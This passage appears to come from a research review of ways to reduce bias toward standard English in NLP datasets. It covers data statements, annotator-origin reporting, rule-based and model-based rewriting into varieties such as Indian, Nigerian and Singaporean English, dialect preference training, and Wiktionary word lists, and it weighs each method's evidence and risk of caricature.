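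## Recording origins and adding missing varieties

Researchers have proposed two main remedies for biased English datasets. One is to record whose English a dataset contains and who labelled it. The other is to add the missing varieties, using either real text or standard English that a program has rewritten into those varieties. Some of the earlier cases had their own remedies, such as training name recognisers on American and worldwide news together, keeping separate hate-speech labels for each country, and telling annotators an author's likely dialect.

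| Remedy | What it could repair | Main cost | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data statements | Users' ignorance of a dataset's gaps | Staff time and annotators' privacy | Counting the papers that give such details |
| Rewriting by grammatical rules | Missing grammar | Little per sentence, once the rules exist | Speakers' checks and question answering |
| Rewriting by language models, with local raters | Missing grammar, spelling and vocabulary | Raters in every country | Speakers' preferences and identification of varieties |
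| Further training of a model | Replies that come only in standard English | Computing power and some general ability | Judgements by two people per variety |
| Volunteer word lists | Missing vocabulary | Free, but someone local must check them | Word counts on Reddit |

Documenting a dataset's origins takes the least work of these measures, but it doesn't change what a system learns. Adding rewritten text does change it, though the largest gains come on tests produced by the same program that rewrote the text.

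### Data statements

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that every new language dataset come with a description of its contents, writers and annotators. The full version has nine fields, which the table fills in for an invented dataset of 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs about food that people in the United States labelled "clear" or "confusing".

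| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Which texts, and why | Random paragraphs from food articles, for training a readability checker |
| Language variety | A standard code and a description | "en"; mostly American spelling, with some British and Indian usage |
| Speaker demographic | Who wrote or spoke the texts | Volunteer Wikipedia editors; ages and countries unknown |
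| Annotator demographic | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language, social class and training | 12 residents of Ohio aged 21 to 64; 7 women, 5 men; 9 white, 3 Black; 11 native speakers of English, 1 of Spanish; mostly middle class; no linguistic training |
| Speech situation | Time, place, medium and audience | Edited writing for the general public, copied in March 2026 |
| Text characteristics | Genre and topic | Encyclopedia articles on dishes and ingredients |
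| Recording quality | Sound and video equipment | Not applicable |
| Other | Anything else relevant | Two researchers from Ohio chose the topics |
| Provenance appendix | Statements for any source datasets | None available |

A textbook publisher in Nairobi could see from the dataset's record of its annotators' origins that no Kenyan had judged the paragraphs, and could ask Kenyan teachers to relabel a sample. For papers that reuse a dataset, Bender and Friedman suggest a summary of 60 to 100 words with a pointer to the full record.

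They also wrote a statement for a real collection of about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to an Australian cooking programme. The expert annotators were 16 people chosen for their understanding of feminism, and only one of them listed English as a native language, alongside Danish. Another 1,065 people labelled tweets through a crowdsourcing site, and only their countries of residence are known. The statement gives readers good reason to wonder whether the experts understood Australian jokes, but it can't show whether they did.

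A completed form can still leave out what a reader needs. The statement for *NatCS* (2023), a dataset of customer-service conversations, gives the language as American English and describes the annotators as proficient in it and trained in linguistics. It states that no detailed demographics are available beyond a mix of men and women of various ages, so readers can't tell which country the annotators lived in. By contrast, *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) reports that its four annotators were African American students aged 20 to 28 who spoke African American Language. Readers can see why these people were suitable and that nobody older took part.

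#### Countries as well as native languages

Bender and Friedman's list of annotator details includes native language but not country. A Nigerian and an American could both enter "English" but label the same comment differently. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective tasks, such as judging hate speech, give annotators' countries of residence and origin, along with their age, gender and political orientation. Recording both countries is useful because a Nigerian who has lived in Toronto for 30 years may judge English differently from one who still lives in Nigeria.

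Nwatu and colleagues record the country a dataset represents separately from the country where its creators work. They also record whether the evidence for the represented country is direct or inferred, and they don't count language alone as direct evidence. If an American university collected Indian tweets, the represented country would be India and the producer would be the United States. Their scheme has no separate entry for the annotators' country, which could be India, the United States, or somewhere else.

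### What documentation can't do

Bender and Friedman illustrate the benefits of data statements with an imaginary hospital in the American Midwest that tracks disease outbreaks through Twitter. A hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts the system and finds that it misses local trends. Its language detector, trained on edited American and British English, discards Nigerian tweets as "not English". With a data statement for the detector, the hospital's staff could have spotted the mismatch and asked for a different one.

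The story is plausible, since real language detectors reject more tweets in African American English. But the data statement would help only if the staff in Abuja checked every component, recognised the problem and found a better detector, which might not exist. Bender and Friedman show with two worked examples that data statements can be written, but they acknowledge that the statements don't solve bias by themselves and that nobody could test their effects before people used them widely.

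A statement also can't show what caused an error. If the readability checker from the invented dataset marks Indian recipes as confusing, the Ohio annotators' labels are an obvious possible cause, but the recipes may be badly written. To find out, someone would have to ask Indian annotators to label the same paragraphs.

Records of individual annotators are more useful for this kind of check. Maurer and colleagues could recheck the group differences in POPQUORN only because Pei and Jurgens had released the ratings with information about the people who gave them.

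The main risk of recording annotators' origins is to their privacy. In a panel of 12 from one town, an annotator's age, ethnicity and native language may be enough to identify them. Bender and Friedman suggest giving ranges and asking people's permission. They also worry that a strict requirement, though meant to broaden the field's data, could narrow it. They imagine a conference that rejects papers with incomplete statements. Submissions from poorly represented regions then fall, and other researchers reuse old datasets because they can copy the existing statements.

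### How many papers give the details

In another of Bender and Friedman's scenarios, readers by 2022 have come to expect a data statement in NLP papers. Real papers have fallen well short of that. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that annotators' language proficiency was reported for only 24.0% of the annotation tasks they audited. Even that figure may be too high, because they searched for papers that mentioned annotation prominently.

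In 2022 the main NLP conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotators. To see whether it helped, the audit scored each task by

score = details reported / details that apply.

Average scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, increased slightly in 2022, and then grew more slowly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist immediately and substantially improved scores. Scores also levelled off for papers that built datasets, so the slowdown isn't explained by the growing share of papers that used annotators to rate models' answers, which give fewer details. An earlier checklist at another conference may have already raised authors' awareness and improved scores before 2022.

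The score is also a poor measure of whether papers report origins. It counts annotators' countries only for subjective tasks, so the average could rise without any more papers naming a country.

*On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) examined papers that describe datasets from many sciences. Only 3.56% of the papers profiled the annotators, though some of the datasets, such as climate records, may not have needed annotators. Of the papers on language datasets, 17.82% described the circumstances in which people spoke or wrote. That share has risen slightly in recent years, perhaps partly because of Bender and Friedman's proposal.

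### Rewriting standard English by rule

Recording origins does not add missing varieties, such as Nigerian or Singaporean English, to a dataset. In *Multi-VALUE*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) tried to fill such gaps by converting existing datasets into other varieties, which is much cheaper than collecting new data. Their program has 189 rules and covers 50 varieties, and several of the earlier studies used its output. The rules come from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a database in which linguists recorded which of 235 grammatical features occur in each variety and how common they are.

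One rule produces a passive with "give", which is common in colloquial Singapore English. For "The thief was caught by the police", it works like this:

1. A grammar-analysis program identifies the verb ("caught"), the person it happened to ("the thief") and the person who did it ("the police").
2. The rule puts "the thief" first and adds "give".
3. It adds "the police" and the basic form of the verb.

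The result is "The thief give the police catch". Because the meaning stays the same, the original label or answer should still be correct. The program always applies a feature that the database lists as obligatory. It applies moderately common features 60% of the time and rare ones 30% of the time.

#### How native speakers checked the rules

Ziems and colleagues recruited 72 speakers of ten varieties through Mechanical Turk, after a short quiz to check that they used the variety they claimed. The speakers compared about 19,000 pairs of original and converted sentences and marked any changes that sounded ungrammatical. For the 92 rules with enough examples, the majority of speakers accepted at least 81% of the changes, and for 55 rules the majority accepted every change.

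These results are encouraging, but they cover only about half of the 189 rules. There were also 29 speakers of Chicano English and 11 of Indian English, but only one of urban African American English, which is too few for a majority vote.

Rules that are usually reliable can still produce a faulty sentence when several are applied together. If each change has a 90% chance of being right, all four changes in a sentence will be right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). This may be why speakers accepted 82.7% of converted questions in Chicano English but only 66.1% in Indian English, which had more changes per question. The speakers corrected or removed the faulty changes to make a more reliable test set.

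#### Gains from training

Ziems and colleagues then trained RoBERTa to answer questions from CoQA, a benchmark of conversations about short passages. They trained it on the original questions, on questions with features from all the varieties mixed together, or on questions converted into the variety used in the test. The table shows F1 scores.

| Test questions | Trained on standard English | Trained on the mixture | Trained on the same variety |
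|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 81.8 | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| Indian, corrected by speakers | 77.7 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| Indian, program's output | 76.1 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Singaporean, program's output | 68.8 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| African American, program's output | 76.6 | 80.0 | 81.1 |

Training on the mixture improved scores on every non-standard variety in the table but lowered the standard English score by 1.2 points. Training on Indian English recovered 4.2 of the 5.7 points lost on the program's output and 2.8 of the 4.1 lost on the questions that speakers had corrected. The gain on the corrected questions shows that the model learned more than the program's mistakes. But the speakers corrected the program's questions rather than writing their own, so the result is weaker evidence about what an Indian user would type.

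Some of the gain didn't depend on training with the variety being tested. Training on Appalachian English raised the score on the program's Indian English questions from 76.1 to 79.0, more than two thirds of the gain from training on Indian English. The two varieties may share some grammar, or the model may have become better at handling any unusual wording. But on Singaporean English, Appalachian training recovered only 2.4 points, compared with 11.4 from Singaporean training.

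#### What the rules leave out

The program changes grammar but not spelling or vocabulary, so it won't turn "color" into "colour" or write "prepone". Ziems and colleagues explain that no general rules predict a variety's vocabulary, and that many varieties lack the large text collections needed to learn it from examples. So the program can't fix the failures with local abbreviations, names and slang.

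The rules also describe speech better than writing. Ziems and colleagues add that speakers turn features on and off depending on the situation, whereas a rule can only apply them at a fixed rate.

### Local raters for nine varieties

In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) added spelling and vocabulary. They used language models to write conversations between a user and a chatbot, then convert them from standard American English into Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. This produced about 400,000 conversations.

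#### Who rated the features

Three people per variety rated the features of Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. The Nigerian raters were Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, and the Philippine raters came from Cebuano, Ilocano and Tagalog backgrounds. Oh and colleagues used one linguist each for American, Australian, British and Canadian English.

The raters judged how common each feature was in their country, not just in their own speech. In the varieties with three raters, all three agreed on whether a feature was present in 82.1% of cases, and between 76.0% and 89.4% for individual varieties. That sounds high, but the figure isn't adjusted for chance. If each rater independently answered "present" with probability *p*, all three would agree with probability

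*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³.

Chance agreement is 25% if *p* is 0.5 but 73% if *p* is 0.9, so 82.1% could be far above chance or only a little above it. Because there was only one person from each ethnic group, the disagreements also can't show whether Igbo and Hausa speakers use English differently or two individuals had different opinions.

The human raters, who supplied the local knowledge, saw the vocabulary lists only after GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had proposed the words and spellings and another model had filtered them. The raters could reject a bad suggestion, but a Nigerian word that the models didn't know was unlikely to reach them. The models also made mistakes when converting the conversations, such as using British spelling for Philippine English, which follows American conventions. Oh and colleagues added another round of checks to catch these errors, but it relied partly on a language model's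 ratings.

#### Features for users and features for chatbots

Raters also decided whether a chatbot should use each feature. In some varieties they rejected up to 90% of the features listed in eWAVE. For example, they considered the filler "like" common in speech but unsuitable for a chatbot. Oh and colleagues therefore made one version of the conversations with all the features people use and another with only those the raters considered suitable for a chatbot.

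In a later test, native speakers of six varieties preferred replies from the second version 81% of the time and from the first 4% of the time. The preference was weakest in India, where 41% of answers were neutral. This is evidence that many people don't want a chatbot to copy their most informal grammar. However, the people who rated the features had been told that models should give grammatically correct replies, which may have encouraged them to reject features that break standard rules.

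#### Comparison with earlier programs

About 99% of the time, speakers preferred the new conversations to those from Trans-EnV, an earlier program that has a language model apply eWAVE's rules. The versions below of the opening of a reply about a road trip show why Trans-EnV was easy to beat.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Standard American | "That sounds like an exciting adventure!" |
| Multi-VALUE | "That sound an exciting adventure!" |
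| Trans-EnV | "That is sounding like a, like, exciting adventure, but!" |
| DialectLLM, for chatbots | "That there sounds like an exciting adventure!" |

The DialectLLM version is the most readable of the three rewrites, but many Australians would probably find "That there sounds" odd from a chatbot. Later in the reply, "full parking lots" becomes "chockers car parks", although Australians more often say that a car park *is* chockers. To show that the text is natural, speakers would have to compare it with conversations written by people in their country, because text can be better than an awkward program's output and still sound unnatural.

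#### Whether models can identify a variety

Oh and colleagues tested 17 models on choosing a conversation's variety of English from a list and picking the most suitable reply. The best model scored around 70%. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic has since replaced, recognised Canadian English only 33% of the time and called it American 31% of the time.

They argue that a model that can't identify a variety can't reliably understand a request. For example, a shopping assistant should look for underwear when a British user asks for red pants. But they didn't test whether better identification leads to better answers. In the sarcasm tests described earlier, telling a model which country a comment came from hardly helped.

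Training on the conversations raised accuracy on short conversations from about 30% to about 90%. The same rules generated the training and test conversations, though with different starting words, so a model could do well by learning patterns specific to those rules. Oh and colleagues ran a better test on real texts from the International Corpus of English, after removing those with obvious clues such as place names. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B on these texts from 38.9% to 58.3%, a much smaller but still substantial gain.

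### Understanding a variety and writing it

A model may understand Indian English and still reply only in standard American English. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tried to change this in small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They first trained the models on about 20 million tokens from 18 national parts of the International Corpus of English. They then trained some versions on general conversations and others on answers that Multi-VALUE had converted into Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

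Finally, they used three methods to train the models to prefer dialectal answers. One of them, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from pairs in which the converted answer is marked as better than the standard one. The other two, GRPO and GSPO, have the model write several answers and reward the best by

*R* = 0.8·*D* + 0.1·*M*₁ + 0.1·*M*₂,

where *D* measures how many dialect features a program detects and *M*₁ and *M*₂ measure how well the answer keeps the intended meaning.

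This last stage changed what the models wrote much more than it changed their test scores. For Northern British English, Llama scored 79.5% on sentiment before it and between 79.9% and 80.8% after it, depending on the method. The three methods' scores differed by less than a point, but when two judges had to choose the most dialectal of their answers, they picked DPO's 52% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

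#### What the judges recognised

Only two native or near-native speakers judged each variety, so these results are tentative. They compared answers from Llama trained on converted text with answers from the ordinary version. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect-trained model's answers more dialectal 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. The two judges of Australian English had an agreement score of just 0.02, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Australian features may be harder to notice, or the model may not have learned them.

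Llama trained with GRPO produced the most features according to the detector, but in every variety the judges found its answers less dialectal than those from the other two methods. Painter and colleagues suggest that eWAVE's list is a poor target, because it records which features exist in a variety rather than which ones make a text sound like it. A model can raise its score by adding detectable features that nobody would use together.

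The judges also had to pick the more dialectal answer, which isn't necessarily the better one. Gemma's reply "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating" is recognisably Indian English, but an Indian user might find it patronising. In Oh and colleagues' test, speakers mostly preferred replies with fewer dialect features. Painter and colleagues argue that people should at least be able to choose a reply in their own variety, but they didn't ask whether anyone would.

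The training had other drawbacks. Gemma's score on GLUE, a set of general language tests, fell from 62.8 to 50.6 after the extra pretraining and recovered little afterwards. Qwen's score fell from 68.4 to 59.1 and regained about half of the loss. A company would also need to train a version for each variety and work out which one to give each user.

### Wiktionary as a source of local words

Wiktionary could supply some of the vocabulary that grammatical rules miss, at almost no cost. Its Kenyan and Pakistani lists are small, but Wong found 1,493 entries for Philippine English, compared with 93 in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, and 450 for Malaysian English, compared with 19.

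Volunteers have not removed the regional imbalance, though. Across the 12 countries Wong examined, 61% of Wiktionary's entries were American or British, compared with 81% in the Oxford dictionary. Wiktionary had 183 times as many American entries as Kenyan ones. (Some entries count for more than one country.)

This could mean that most of the volunteers are American or British, but Wong didn't measure where they live. The Oxford dictionary's professional editors produced an even stronger imbalance, and both groups may rely on published sources that contain little Kenyan English. Volunteers also may not know the variety they describe. Wong cites the Scots-language Wikipedia, where someone who didn't speak Scots had written nearly half the articles. Researchers could test for a skew among Wiktionary's editors by comparing the locations on their profiles with the varieties they add.

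#### The test on Reddit

Wong then checked whether each variety's listed words were most common in the Reddit community for the matching country. In the posts that start discussions, this was true for all six inner-circle varieties. In the comments below those posts, it was true only for the Irish, Australian and Canadian words.

Words that Wiktionary lists as New Zealand English were most common in comments from the Philippines. Two of them, "mo" (a moustache) and "po" (a chamber pot), are also very common words in Tagalog. "Mo" appeared 404 times per 100,000 words in the Philippine comments and 0.6 times in the New Zealand ones. A program that used the list to find New Zealand English would therefore collect a lot of Tagalog.

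A listed phrase may also be rare in practice. In the New Zealand community, Wong found "suck the kumara" only six times and "jack a dandy" not at all. If a program inserted such phrases into a chatbot's replies, New Zealanders might find them as strange as anyone else would. The word lists are most useful for helping a system recognise unfamiliar words or giving local reviewers a first draft to correct.

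### Caricature and national voices

A synthetic text can be a caricature of a variety even if every feature in it is genuine. If a variety has ten common features and a typical speaker uses three, a program that applies each with a probability of 60% will put about six into a text where all ten could occur. The ten features describe a whole population, but the program applies them as if they described one person. DialectLLM uses local ratings to remove many unsuitable features, but it applies the rest with the same probabilities as Multi-VALUE.

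Ziems and colleagues make users of their program agree not to use it for mockery or impersonation. That may discourage deliberate abuse, but a developer with good intentions can still train a chatbot on exaggerated text. Speakers had already rated GPT-3.5's replies as more stereotyping when those replies were meant to match their style. To test directly for caricature, researchers could mix synthetic texts with human-written ones, then ask speakers which were real and whether any seemed to make fun of them.

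National labels can make the problem worse by combining features that different people use. One of Oh and colleagues' raters commented that a feature was common in Dublin. If the raters score it as common in Ireland, the program may put it in the same sentence as a feature from Cork. Majority voting can instead remove a feature from Nigerian English if the Igbo rater recognises it but the Yoruba and Hausa raters don't, which makes recruiting across ethnic groups less helpful.

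DialectLLM covers nine varieties of English, but its American variety is the standard one, so it leaves out African American English. Multi-VALUE includes African American, Appalachian and Chicano English because it draws on eWAVE, which covers varieties within countries as well as national ones.

Changing the language also leaves the original content in place. In the Australian road-trip reply, the chatbot still recommends Yelp and family-owned diners. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that American assumptions remain in their conversations. They avoided adapting the content because language models tended to replace it with exaggerated stereotypes.

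They suggest using feedback to adapt the features to each user, which would depend less on guessing a person's speech from their country. A cautious approach would be for a chatbot to start by matching a user's spelling, such as "colour", which is unlikely to seem mocking, and to use local grammar only when asked.
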